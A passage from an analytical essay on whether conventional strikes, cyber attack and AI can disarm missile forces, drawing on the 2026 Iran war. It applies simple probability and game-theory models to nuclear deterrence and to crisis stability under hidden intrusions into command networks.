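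Several pressures could have lowered *a* and *s* in March. Fewer than 180 of about 470 launchers were operational, according to a separate Israeli count in The Jerusalem Post (2026), and many of the others were stuck in collapsed tunnels. The newspaper also reported growing signs that launch crews were refusing to operate. Crews willing to fire faced drones overhead and mines on the roads. Iran may also have chosen to save missiles for a longer war, in which case the attackers did not cause all of the fall. *Race to the Bottom* considered launcher losses the most likely cause, but it appeared in early March, two months before the leaked assessments.

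Repair explains much of the gap between the March and May figures. On 11 March Israeli officials counted a third of the launchers as destroyed and another third as damaged. If Iran had repaired every damaged launcher and lost no others, it would have had about 333 of 500, or 67 percent, close to the 70 percent The New York Times reported. But the bombing continued for four more weeks, so Iran presumably lost more. The Israeli total also included fixed launchers, while the leaked percentages covered only mobile ones, which are harder to find. New launchers and errors in either count could explain the rest of the gap.

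Errors of this kind are common because a wrecked launcher and a hidden one can look alike from the air. Crews may attack the same wreck twice or hit a decoy. After the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO inspectors found fewer than 20 destroyed Serbian tanks, although the alliance had claimed about a third of Serbia's armour. If a fifth of Israel's 300 early claims were decoys and a fifth of the remainder were repeat hits, the true number of launchers hit would have been 192.

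Crews can also hide launchers among ordinary vehicles. On 8 March American or Israeli aircraft hit a vehicle inspection centre in the city of Zanjan, where an independent analyst had identified a hidden launcher in satellite images, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 9, 2026* (2026).

The results were still much better than in 1991. Both governments published videos that show their aircraft destroying dozens of mobile launchers, whereas the coalition in 1991 could not confirm destroying a single Scud launcher. If Iran started with around 500 launchers, most of them mobile, even the leaked estimates imply that it had lost at least 100 without replacing them. Secretaryrofdefenserock concludes from the leaks that aircraft cannot reliably destroy mobile launchers and that two more months of bombing would probably not have changed the result.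 The first claim is fair if "reliably" means destroying nearly all of them. The second is harder to defend because, as Secretaryrofdefenserock acknowledges, nobody outside government knows how much of the bombing was aimed at mobile launchers.

Bombing seems to have damaged Iran's missile stockpile less than its launchers. A 30 percent drop from an estimated pre-war stock of 2,500 is 750 missiles, and Caine said that Iran had fired more than 500 by 4 March. Bombs could therefore have destroyed at most about 250 stored missiles, plus however many Iran replaced. Either the tunnels protected the stockpile very well, or Iran started the war with more than 2,500 missiles.

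Suppression was valuable even though it was temporary. *Race to the Bottom* assumes that defenders fired an average of 2.5 interceptors at each missile. On that assumption, the Emirates and the American units there needed about 206 interceptors a day at first, but only about 20 a day after missile fire fell. At the initial rate, the Emirates could have run short within days or a week. The saving lasted only as long as the attackers kept flying, which used up their own weapons. The New York Times counted about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, more than 1,000 Tomahawks and more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors used by American forces.

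### How much credit cyber attack, jamming and AI deserve

In the first days of the war, Louise Marie Hurel asked in RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* whether cyber attack is mainly useful for opening the way to a first strike or can also sustain the effects of bombing. In Ukraine and Venezuela it had mattered most at the beginning, when the attacker had the most control over conditions. Caine said Cyber Command did both in Iran, acting first and then continuing to add effects for at least the first 57 hours.

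The timing of Iran's launches fits poorly with the larger claims about cyber attack. Caine said that the opening cyber and space operations left Iran unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively". But Iran fired about 100 missiles at Israel on the first day and 165 at the Emirates in the first two days, its heaviest fire of the war. Missile fire then fell as bombs hit the launchers and tunnels. If cyber attack alone had disabled the launchers, missile fire should have fallen at the start.

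Cyber attack may still have reduced the size of the first salvos. *Race to the Bottom* found them less coordinated than in June 2025, when Iran could fire 40 to 50 missiles at once, and suggests that small units were following plans approved in advance. Disrupted networks would produce that pattern, but so would the bombing of headquarters and the deaths of commanders. American forces say they hit more than 2,000 command and control sites. An analyst could separate these causes only by comparing units that lost their communication links with units that were only bombed, and neither side has published such records.

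Caine's claims also concerned communications and sensors, rather than the launch computers that the disputed American operation in 2019 reportedly targeted. There is a clearer case from June 2025 of a cyber attack keeping missiles on their launchers, but those were anti-aircraft missiles. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) quotes officials as saying that Cyber Command helped prevent Iran from firing them at the American aircraft bombing its nuclear sites. The operators attacked a device elsewhere on a connected network, which was easier than breaking into systems at the fortified sites. Such attacks protect bombers and so help them hunt for launchers, but they do not stop a ballistic missile.

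Hurel thought that cyber espionage might be as important as disruption. Israel had already gained access to Iranian security and traffic cameras, which, together with a tip from a CIA source, helped it find Khamenei. The same approach could help find launchers. *Race to the Bottom* attributes the successful hunt partly to intelligence on launcher bases and dispersal routes that the attackers had gathered before the war, though it does not specify how they got it. If some of it came from hacked networks, cyber operations would deserve some credit for the launchers that bombs destroyed, but nobody could measure how much.

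The effects of electronic attack are no easier to isolate. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, lists EA-18G and EC-130H jamming aircraft alongside bombers, fighters and armed drones, but does not describe what the jamming achieved.

There is even less evidence on the role of AI. The campaign averaged more than 340 targets a day. Software like Maven could account for some of that speed, but so could the large number of aircraft, years of planning and the weakness of Iran's defences. The official totals do not separate targets that software proposed from those that people found, or record how often staff rejected a proposal. Even a complete list of the launchers Maven found would not be enough to measure its contribution without an estimate of how many of them analysts would have found anyway.

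Speed can also leave less time for checking. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school at Minab, in southern Iran. Hegseth told a BBC reporter on 4 March that the Pentagon was investigating and never targeted civilians. When then asked whose munition it was, he repeated that the Pentagon was investigating. His answers did not establish who had hit the school or why.

Whether AI was at fault depends on the cause. An outdated entry in a target database could put a school on a strike list without AI, although software that processes such entries quickly could make the mistake harder to catch. A classifier that mistook the school for a military building would be a more direct failure of AI, while a weapon that missed its intended target might have nothing to do with AI. To tell which of these happened, investigators would need to know who or what proposed the target, how old the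 supporting data were and what checks came before approval.

### Weak air defences and conventional warheads

Iran was unusually exposed to this kind of campaign. Israel had begun destroying Iran's best air defences in 2024, including the radar of a Russian-made S-300 battery. Footage that Lair describes from an air defence command centre near the Natanz nuclear site suggested that early-warning radars and missile batteries did not share data well. In 2026 the Israeli military reported air superiority over parts of Iran within 24 hours, and American officials later said they had destroyed about 80 percent of the country's air defence systems.

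Analysts disagree about how freely drones could then operate. *Race to the Bottom* says they flew over Iran "with near impunity", while secretaryrofdefenserock considers the remaining defences a real threat to slow, low-flying aircraft. Losses probably varied by region and altitude. Iran is so large and mountainous that the available drones could not have watched all of it even if nobody had shot at them.

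Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, so the attackers could treat a 90 percent drop in missile fire as a great success and leave the rest to interceptors. Some missiles still got through and killed people, but no single missile could destroy a city. Erica Lonergan, a cyber specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called the operations in Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in 2026 "ideal use cases" for cyber support to conventional forces. She told The Record that she would not generalise from them to a conflict with an adversary like China.

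## How many launchers would survive an attack

An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power must worry about the last few launchers far more than Iran's attackers did, so the average number of survivors matters less than the chance that none survives. A simple model shows the difference between the two, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real force.

### The chance that none survives

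Let *N* be the number of launchers and *p* the chance that the attack disables any given one before it fires. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', then

average number of survivors = *N* × (1 − *p*)

chance that none survives = *p*ᴺ

| Chance of disabling each launcher | Average left of 10 | Chance that none of 10 survives | Average left of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives |
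|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 | 35 percent | 10 | 0.003 percent |
| 95 percent | 0.5 | 60 percent | 5 | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent | 1 | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.01 | 99 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

An attack with a 95 percent chance of disabling each of 100 launchers has only a 0.6 percent chance of disabling all of them, though it would be a major success in a conventional war. Against 10 launchers, the same attack has a 60 percent chance of disabling them all. For a 90 percent chance of leaving none, the attack can fail against each launcher no more than about 1 time in 100 if there are 10 launchers, and about 1 time in 1,000 if there are 100.

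Fetter and Glaser (2005), in *Counterforce Revisited*, considered counterforce useless between the United States and the Soviet Union, but thought Washington might choose it to limit the damage a small nuclear force could do. They saw a benefit only under narrow conditions, and warned against relying on counterforce to support a more assertive foreign policy.

The number of targets also depends on the alert level. A hundred launchers parked in ten garrisons are ten targets. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each garrison, an average of five launchers survive, but the chance that none survives is 60 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if each launcher were a separate target with the same odds. Dispersing the launchers removes that advantage and probably also lowers *p*.

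The war with Iran gives a rough idea of *p* for mobile launchers today. If 70 to 75 percent of them survived, as the leaked American assessments held, *p* was 25 to 30 percent. At 30 percent, the chance of eliminating every launcher in a force of only ten is about six in a million. The attackers used conventional weapons and aimed many of them at other things, which lowered *p*, but they also had 38 days and faced weak air defences, which raised it.

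### When one flaw disables every launcher

The independence assumption fails if the launchers share a part, a program or a link. Let *c* be the chance that a shared flaw disables all of them at once. If it does not, the rest of the attack works as before, so

chance that none survives = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ᴺ

With 100 launchers and *p* at 95 percent, raising *c* from zero to 50 percent increases the chance of complete success from 0.6 percent to just over 50 percent, while the average number of survivors falls only from 5 to 2.5. An attack that left the same average of 2.5 through independent failures would have an 8 percent chance of complete success. Common-mode failure therefore matters much more for disarming a nuclear state than for ordinary missile defence, which benefits mainly from the lower average.

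But 2.5 is an average of the two likely outcomes. If the flaw works, no launchers survive, and if it fails, about five do. If the attacker has relied on the flaw and prepared a weaker strike, with *p* at 30 percent, either none survive or about 70 do.

*c* reflects the attacker's uncertainty as much as the enemy's weakness. The flaw will either work on the day or not, and the attacker may have no way of finding out beforehand. In a March 2026 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that nobody can test malicious code on the real nuclear networks, because the test might look like the start of a first strike.

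Because of the same difficulty, Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyber weapons would do much to tempt a state into a preventive nuclear attack. But they think a state that had already decided to attack might add an unproven cyber weapon in the hope of reducing the retaliation. In the formula, such a state benefits from any *c* above zero, as long as the cyber attack does not warn the enemy.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives how much an attacker must value success for a first strike to be worthwhile. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, that value must exceed *D* × (1 − π) / π, where *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of disarming the enemy. Success would have to be worth more than about 168 times the damage if that chance is 0.6 percent, but only more than the damage itself if it is 50 percent.

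Modest variety protects a force well. If the flaw affects only 80 of the 100 launchers, the rest of the attack must eliminate every one of the other 20, and the chance of complete success drops from 50 to 18 percent. Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to keep this kind of variety in their command systems, with separate networks, frequencies and software, and some non-digital equipment. That is plausible for the richest states, but the American audits of weapon security are a reason not to assume it.

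The command network is the widest common mode of failure. Fetter and Sankaran note that disabling it could in theory incapacitate land missiles, submarines and bombers together. States have prepared for this. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the more common account, in which Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff did not respond, and notes disagreement over whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. Under either arrangement, cutting off the capital would not guarantee that retaliation is prevented.

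Large satellite networks could also help orders get through. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with 30,000 Starlink-like satellites, about two dozen would be high in the sky above any point on earth, so shooting down a few would achieve little. But thousands of identical satellites probably run the same software, so an attacker who found one flaw might disable many of them at once, as happened to the modems of Viasat's customers. Replacing a few large satellites with many small ones therefore protects much better against missiles than against a shared flaw.

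An attack can also fail against many launchers for the same reason. Suppose an attack should disable each of 100 launchers with 99 percent probability, but there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy has a countermeasure the attacker has never seen, which would lower that probability to 50 percent. The chance of disabling every launcher falls from 37 to 29 percent, and if the countermeasure exists, about 50 launchers survive instead of one. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that existing studies overlook this kind of possibility when they implicitly assume that crews will operate their launchers badly, and so vastly underestimate how hard the launchers are to track.

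### Combining cyber attack, strikes and interceptors

No serious plan would depend on a single method. A missile reaches its target only if its launcher escapes the cyber attack, then escapes the physical strike, and the missile then gets past the interceptors. If the chances of stopping it at these stages are *a*, *b* and *m*, and the stages are independent, the chance that it gets through is

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*)

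If a cyber attack disables half the launchers, a strike destroys 90 percent of launchers and interceptors stop 80 percent of the missiles fired, and these methods fail independently, the share of missiles that get through is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 percent. A single method that is 99 percent effective would give the same result. The table applies these rates to 100 launchers, each carrying one missile, and varies only how the failures overlap.

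| How the failures overlap | Average number of launchers that fire | Average number of missiles that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap beyond chance | 5 | 1 | 37 percent |
| Every launcher the strike misses also escapes the cyber attack | 10 | 2 | 13 percent |
| The cyber attack disables every launcher the strike misses | 0 | 0 | 100 percent |
| The interceptors stop either every missile or none | 5 | 1 | 80 percent |

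The second row is more realistic than the third, which planners would prefer. A launcher in a tunnel with its radio off is hard both to find and to hack. An old, undocumented launcher may be missing from both the target list and the attacker's collection of software. In such cases, multiplying the three percentages underestimates how many launchers survive.

A cyber attack can also help the strike directly. Fetter and Sankaran describe two reported cases. In 1995 a secret Pentagon unit used a bug on a Serbian telephone line to feed false information to air defences as NATO aircraft flew in. In 2007 Israel reportedly broke the link between Syria's radars and its operators' screens, then bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor without losing an aircraft. Both victims were relatively weak. And if the aircraft need the hack to get through, the strike will fail when the hack does.

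In both the first and last rows of the table, an average of one missile gets through. The usual bad outcome in the first row is one or two missiles, while the last row has a 20 percent chance that about five arrive together. Interceptors may well fail together like this, since a decoy that fools one is likely to fool the others.

American interceptors can't yet do what the table assumes. Pimpale counts 44 that can defend the country against ICBMs, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Against 100 missiles, they would stop about 24. Against five, firing eight interceptors at each missile would give a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, if the misses are independent and every target is real. But if each of the five released nine convincing decoys, there would be 50 objects and only 44 interceptors. Winter-Levy notes that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. A small number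 of interceptors is most useful after something else has removed most of the missiles, which is why China and Russia may worry about a defence that could never stop a full attack.

### Submarines

Disabling every land launcher does not disarm a state that has missile submarines at sea. Each submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of eliminating all the land launchers and a 50 percent chance of sinking each of four submarines on patrol. The chance of eliminating all the launchers and submarines is 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or about 5.6 percent. Raising the chance of success on land to 100 percent would increase this only to about 6.3 percent.

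AI's ability to expose submarines depends first on sensors. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a magnetic sensor, better than any in service, that could detect a submarine 5 km away. Watching the whole area continuously would take millions of these sensors. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones, roughly as many as the commercial aircraft in flight at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, roughly as many as the ships at sea.

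Pimpale is more hopeful about satellites. Their radar might detect the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface, and their laser pulses might find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. But according to Fetter and Sankaran's figures, a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of only 10 to 20 cm, which a radar could detect only if its operators already knew where to look. Their figures also show that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. Drones would have trouble following missile submarines, because only a nuclear-powered drone could match their speed and endurance.

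The Cold War suggests that submarines may not always be safe. At times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the political scientists Lieber and Press. Winter-Levy attributes this success partly to the noise of Soviet submarines and the narrow passages they had to use to reach the open ocean, and doubts that the trailing ever made a disarming strike possible. Russian and Chinese submarines now generally stay closer to home, where their own forces can protect them.

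### Lieber and Press on the new era of counterforce

Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. Their best evidence concerns silos. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), their Belfer Center policy brief based on the article.

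To have a 99 percent chance of destroying one silo, an attacker would have needed 49 such warheads in 1985 but needs only two now. If the attacker fired two warheads at each of the 200 silos in Lieber and Press's example, an average of two silos would survive, with a 13 percent chance that none would. A third warhead per silo would raise that chance to 82 percent. These figures assume that the warheads fail independently, which would not be true of two warheads on the same faulty missile. They also assume that the silos still contain their missiles when the warheads arrive.

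The case that an attack could destroy mobile launchers is weaker. Lieber and Press point to better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors since 1991, and to faster processing of their data, but an attacker that finds a launcher must still destroy it. At 24 nuclear warheads per launcher, destroying 100 dispersed launchers would take 2,400 warheads, and Fetter and Sankaran expect launchers that can leave the road to require more than 24 each. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, had limited the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

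Lieber and Press say that states can still deploy nuclear forces securely, and they do not conclude that deterrence is finished. They expect the strongest states to manage it and weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle. They also oppose further cuts in nuclear weapons, because cuts leave an attacker with fewer targets while the non-nuclear forces that could attack them keep growing. The model supports this argument, since *p*ᴺ rises quickly as *N* falls. Their recommendation that the United States strengthen its counterforce does not follow from the arithmetic, because it depends on whether reducing the damage from a nuclear war is worth making the enemy more afraid of one.

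Specialists disagree about whether such an attack could succeed because they define success differently. As Winter-Levy explains, many academics hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. These academics therefore care about the chance that no weapons survive. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, care about the average number of surviving weapons, because they see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

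### Forecasts that AI could end secure retaliation

Several writers expect AI to make disarming strikes easier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists two ways it could do so: by helping an attacker locate missiles and submarines, and by helping autonomous weapons knock out command systems quickly. Pimpale makes the most detailed case, arguing that the necessary technologies are already known but have been too expensive to build at the required scale. The table compares the situation in 2026 with what Pimpale thinks a state with a large lead in AI could build in the 2030s.

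| Task | Position in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying silos | Feasible with accurate nuclear warheads, if the missiles have not left | Errors of a few metres, so that much smaller warheads are enough |
| Finding mobile launchers | Feasible in garrison, unreliable after dispersal | Near-continuous radar coverage from space |
| Finding submarines | Very difficult in the open ocean | Radar and laser satellites, with drones to follow each submarine |
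| Preventing launch on warning | Missiles from nearby submarines can arrive in about 10 minutes; disruption by hacking is unproven | AI finds software flaws that cause confusion and delay |
| Intercepting the remainder | 44 American interceptors against ICBMs | Thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in space |

The attacker would have to succeed at all of these together. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead could manage this in two to five years, and believes only the United States and China could plausibly try. An attacker would also need leaders willing to start a nuclear war. Pimpale thinks smaller, more accurate warheads could cut the deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make an attack easier to contemplate. Fetter and Sankaran calculate a similar drop for an attack on American silos alone, from 1–7 million deaths to 10,000–40,000. But they expect bomber bases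 and buried command posts to still require large warheads, so a complete attack would kill several million people.

The cost argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. In Pimpale's example, the defence loses the spending race if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but wins if the interceptor costs $100,000. That would require a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's cost, whereas the same article forecasts that AI could cut military costs tenfold. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, and at today's accuracy the defence would need about four interceptors for a 96 percent chance of stopping one missile. For the space-based system, 100,000 interceptors would cost $10 billion at $100,000 each, but $100 billion at $1 million each, before launch costs.

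Even a tenfold cut in costs is ambitious. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to what they deliver, including materials, parts and technicians. If AI made the first two categories free, total costs would fall by a half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would also have to take two-thirds to four-fifths off the rest.

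Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of parts is also largely the cost of engineering work. A star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But the costs of propellant, test ranges and factory floors won't fall in the same way. The schedule for AI itself looks less doubtful. Pimpale expected models to complete software tasks of several days in the early 2030s, and in 2026 they already often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

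Fetter and Sankaran object to the interceptors on other grounds. A missile's motor burns for three to five minutes, and they know of no workable plan for hitting missiles in that time over the interior of Russia or China. Cheap satellites would weaken this objection if the obstacle is the price of keeping enough interceptors overhead, but they would help much less if it is the short time available to detect the launch, decide and reach the missile.

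### Why retaliation may survive advanced AI

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could make every part of a first strike more effective, but they think the ability to retaliate would probably survive, because the attacker must find submarines, mobile launchers and silos at the same moment, without a full rehearsal. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. In the model, a president who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system is badly wrong can put the chance of complete success no higher than about 90 percent, whatever the system reports.

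They also draw on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that AI can improve deception as well as detection, so better methods of searching may be met with better methods of hiding. He further argues that some of the problems may be computationally intractable, so that no realistic amount of computing could solve them. Winter-Levy is not sure about going that far, and rightly, since an attacker may need only a good answer, not the best one. The argument from deception is stronger, because a convincing decoy corrupts the data itself, and faster computing does not fix that.

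Fetter and Sankaran base part of their sceptical argument on a 2020 study that called continued progress in deep learning economically and technically unsustainable, but that progress has continued. Their main conclusion, that no state is likely to gain a *lasting* advantage over a technologically advanced rival, does not depend on the study. They think a rival that falls behind in one technology will look for ways to compensate in others. Horowitz calls it "unclear" whether AI surveillance will undermine retaliation, though he thinks most attackers would hesitate because so many things could go wrong.

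A temporary advantage might be enough, however, since a disarming strike happens only once. Much then depends on whether the attacker's AI improves faster than the defender can adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nuclear forces change slowly. The first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Those eleven years of construction are more than twice the upper end of Pimpale's estimate of two to five years. A threatened state would have to rely on quicker measures, and Winter-Levy says many of these need no advanced technology.

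To protect its launchers, a state would also have to know that they were threatened. Winter-Levy distinguishes between advantages that a rival can see and those it cannot. Nobody could hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit or an ocean full of sensors, so the other side would have years to respond. But a rival would not see an improvement in the software that a state uses to analyse images and signals it already collects. The launchers might become easier to find within months while their owner still believed they were safe.

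## Deterrence and the risk of war in a crisis

A government that wrongly believes its launchers are safe will bargain as though they were. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that this mistake could turn a crisis into a nuclear war. They are sceptical about cyberwar in general and think hacking mostly makes strong states somewhat stronger, but they see attacks on nuclear command networks as a rare and dangerous exception.

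### Visible threats and hidden attacks

Nuclear threats work only if the enemy can see the weapons behind them. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let satellites photograph its bases. This did little to weaken the threat, because knowing about a missile does not make it much easier to stop, and one that gets through can destroy a capital. Each superpower could therefore judge roughly how terrible a war would be, and this shared estimate kept both cautious.

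A cyber attack works only while it stays hidden. An attacker who describes it in enough detail to convince the target also reveals enough for the target to repair the flaw it exploits. A vague threat gives nothing away, but the target cannot tell it from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this dilemma the cyber commitment problem and conclude that cyber attacks are "far better suited for winning than warning". By their account, Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

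Trouble starts when one side secretly uses such an attack against the other's nuclear force. Suppose the leaders of two nuclear states, A and B, each rate winning a crisis at 1, a compromise at 0, backing down at −1 and nuclear war at −100. If B's leaders think A will stand firm with probability *q*, their average result is

standing firm: (1 − *q*) − 100*q*

backing down: −*q*

Standing firm is better only if *q* is below 1 percent. B's leaders may well believe *q* is that low, since A would suffer just as badly in a war.

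But A has hacked B's launch network, and A's leaders think there is a 99.5 percent chance that B cannot fire. If B stands firm, A's average result from standing firm too is 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 100, or about 0.5, which is better than a compromise. Both governments stand firm, each for sensible reasons. Only learning about the hack would make B back down, but A cannot reveal it without losing its advantage.

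This example depends on A being almost certain that B cannot fire. If the chance is only 90 percent, A's average result from standing firm against a firm B is −9.1, and A's leaders should back down. Such an attack is hard to rehearse, so they would seldom have good grounds for 99.5 percent confidence, though they might still feel that confident.

B must also have almost no suspicion that it has been hacked. If B's leaders see a 5 percent chance of a secret hack that would make A stand firm, *q* is at least 5 percent and they should back down. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that nuclear states will gradually begin to suspect such hacks and that this may make them more careful, but they still expect a state to underestimate the damage when an enemy has penetrated its network. That is a reasonable guess, but the danger they describe shrinks quickly as suspicion grows.

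Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the enemy might be unable to counter it. During the Cold War, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American forces could sink its missile submarines and hit its mobile missiles, but kept the vital details secret. A capability that depends on a single software flaw is poorly suited to being revealed, because the enemy can usually repair the flaw.

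### How the danger varies between rivals

Gartzke and Lindsay sort the possible outcomes by whether the attacker has got into the network, whether the target notices, and whether it can repair the damage. A false alarm or planted evidence may also convince a target that there was an intrusion when there was none.

| What the target finds | If nobody has got in | If the attacker has got in |
|---|---|---|
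| Nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| An intrusion it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire in fear | The attacker can demand concessions, or the target may fire in fear |
| An intrusion it believes it has repaired | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

The most dangerous pairing is a strong state against a weak one, such as the United States against North Korea. The strong state can probably break into the weak state's missile systems, and the weak state may not notice. The weak state may also rely on its greater willingness to run risks, without knowing that its missiles will not fire. Between the United States and China, the target has a better chance of detecting the intrusion, which makes the outcomes in the lower rows of the table more likely. Deterrence is most likely to hold between the United States and Russia, because both defend their networks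 well. India and Pakistan are also evenly matched, but their defences are weaker, though perhaps neither is skilled enough to exploit this.

This ranking dates from 2016, when North Korea had not yet flown an ICBM and the two authors rated it the least skilled of the nuclear states in cyber operations. Open-weight AI models now give weaker states better tools for inspecting their own networks. If North Korea uses them well, it will be more likely to notice an intrusion. That makes it less likely to go to war unaware that its missiles have been compromised, but more likely to go to war because it fears losing them.

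An ally that relies on another country's nuclear protection may provoke an enemy without knowing that an intruder has disabled the protector's missiles. If instead the protector can secretly disable the enemy's missiles, its boldness may alarm an ally that does not know the reason for it.

Soper (2017), working at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modeled this argument mathematically in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. The model is a game of chicken, like the example of A and B, in which each side's cyber attack has some chance of stopping the other's missiles. With the payoffs used above, a cyber attack changes the character of the game only when that chance exceeds 99 percent. If only one side's chance is that high, the other side backs down and there is no war.

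That peaceful result requires the weaker side to know that it is weaker. Soper also analyses a version in which each side's capability is hidden from the other. If each side thinks the other is unlikely enough to have a strong capability, one may stand firm whatever its own capability, while the other stands firm whenever its capability is strong. A weak state can then stand firm against a strong one without knowing that its opponent is strong, as in the first row of the table.

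Soper finds that if both sides can use cyber attacks, the risk of a full nuclear exchange stays the same below the threshold and falls above it. His model counts an exchange only when missiles from both sides get through, so this risk excludes cases where only one country is hit. The table applies his formulas to the payoffs above, assuming neither side can predict what the other will do, and adds the chance that at least one country suffers a nuclear attack.

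| Chance that each cyber attack works | Crises in 10,000 where both stand firm | Both countries hit | At least one country hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 99.5 percent | 10,000 | 0.25 | About 100 |

Below the threshold, the cyber attacks make both sides just bold enough to cancel the attacks' protective effect on nuclear exchanges, and one-sided nuclear attacks become more common. Above it, both sides always stand firm, and the chance that at least one suffers a nuclear attack rises a hundredfold. In the model, a country that suffers a one-sided nuclear attack is no worse off than one that backed down. Soper drops this assumption in a later variant.

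### Pressure to fire first

Many earlier writers worried more about a hack that the target discovers than about one that nobody notices. A government that thinks it is about to lose its missiles may decide to fire them while it can. Lewis and Unal apply this to North Korea and Iran. They argue that it makes little difference whether American hacking really worked or was mainly a bluff, because a government that believes in it will be less confident that its missiles will launch, which may lead to escalation in a conflict.

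They add that a bluff is also risky, because the other side may call it. An attacker that overrates a cyber weapon may also send signals it cannot back up.

The pressure to fire early is most plausible for theatre missiles with conventional warheads. If bombers are already on their way, a government that fires early may lose little that it would not lose anyway. The argument is weaker for nuclear missiles. Suppose leaders rate the damage from an enemy's first strike at 100 and the damage from a nuclear war they start themselves at 80, because their missiles would destroy some of the enemy's. If they wait and no attack comes, they lose nothing. Firing first is better only if they put the chance of an attack above 80 percent. A small arsenal could destroy only a little of a large one, so firing first might reduce the damage only to 99, and the leaders would have to put the chance of an attack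 above 99 percent.

Leaders who discover that their missiles have been hacked will think an attack is more likely, because an enemy who can disable the missiles has less reason to hold back. But they also have less to gain from firing first, because the missiles may not work.

Leaders under attack may not reason this way. Gartzke and Lindsay think the pressure is worst when the target finds only part of the intrusion and does not realise that it has already lost the weapons it hopes to use. The attacker may then see the target's alarm and strike before it loses its advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay also think a government that learns how weak its position is might instead accept a compromise. That compromise might not last, since the target could back out after repairing its network.

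### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

Reading messages in a command network requires much the same access as blocking them. Spies and attackers both look for flaws, map the network and try to stay hidden, and their methods may differ only in the last step. Lindsay (2019) notes that states have reasons to enter these networks for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war, although remote access and covert control are extremely difficult.

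Attackers have to break into networks early, so code that a defender discovers during a crisis may be years old, and the defender cannot tell from its age what its owners now intend. Even a government that studies an enemy's command network to avoid disturbing it has to break into that network to study it.

Finding an intruder in its network should alarm a government more if it expected little spying. Suppose leaders put the chance that a rival is about to attack at 1 percent, and assume that such a rival would certainly have an intruder in their network. If they think a peaceful rival would have one 80 percent of the time, finding the intruder raises their estimate of the chance of attack to only about 1.2 percent. If they think a peaceful rival would have one only 5 percent of the time, their estimate rises to about 17 percent. The discovery is therefore much more dangerous when a government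 believed its network was secure.

### The wargame experiment

No nuclear power is publicly known to have faced this situation in a serious crisis, so researchers have to simulate it. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams at the Naval War College, universities, a nuclear weapons laboratory and other sites, including some in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 percent of the players were American, 16 percent had nuclear expertise and 15 percent had cyber expertise.

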